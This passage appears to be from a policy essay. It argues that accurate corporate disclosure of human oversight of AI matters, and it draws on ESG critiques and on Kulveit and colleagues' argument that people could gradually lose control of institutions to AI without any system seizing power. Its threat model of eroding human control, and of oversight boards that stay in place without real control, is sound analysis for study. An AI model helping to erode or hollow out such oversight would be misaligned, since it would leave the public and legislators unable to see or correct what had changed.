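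Some critics of ESG think disclosure did harm by taking the place of regulation. Tariq Fancy, who used to run sustainable investing at BlackRock, has argued since 2021 that ESG products act as a placebo, persuading the public that markets are dealing with climate change and so delaying laws that would address it. Green argues similarly about AI in a 2021 paper on government algorithms, saying that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate when officials should be asking whether to use it at all.

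Measurement can also lead to regulation, as it did in Surat, where the emissions permit market relied on readings from factory monitors. Which side is right depends largely on what companies have to disclose. A regulator can set a legal minimum for the share of AI errors that human reviewers catch, but can do very little with a statement that the board takes human oversight seriously. If lawmakers accept such statements instead of regulating, the critics' objection will hold for AI too.

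### Why false claims would matter beyond one company

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and officials. Staff can object to a bad instruction or make an exception when a rule doesn't fit a case. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Loss of control in one area then spreads to others, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence legislation.

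Competition drives the process. Kulveit et al. expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. The insurer spends about $10 reviewing each denial, while a competitor whose staff click "approve" without reading spends almost nothing. If the competitor can publish the same sentence about human review, customers have no reason to pay more for actual review.

The paper does not discuss corporate disclosures, but its proposals depend on accurate ones. It recommends tracking human influence, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and notes that many areas have no external reference point for such measurements. Suppose 40 insurers each issue 100,000 denials a year, and their handlers properly consider 90% of these denials in 2026 but only 30% in 2031. By then, 2.4 million decisions a year will have passed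 from people to software. If all 40 insurers still state that a human reviews every decision, a statistician who relies on those statements will record no change.

Kulveit's team suggests laws requiring human oversight as one remedy, but it regards limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and expects companies to have strong incentives to evade them. False claims of oversight would make these limits appear to work when they were failing. The team also warns that oversight boards could remain in place without real control, much as the organisations Meyer and Rowan described kept structures that had little to do with their daily work.

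This argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the decline it predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Accurate disclosure would not stop the decline, because an insurer under pressure could honestly report that its handlers now review nothing. Customers might benefit if the AI made fewer mistakes than the handlers had. But disclosure would let legislators see what had changed and decide whether to allow it, which they cannot do while every insurer reports that a human is still in charge.
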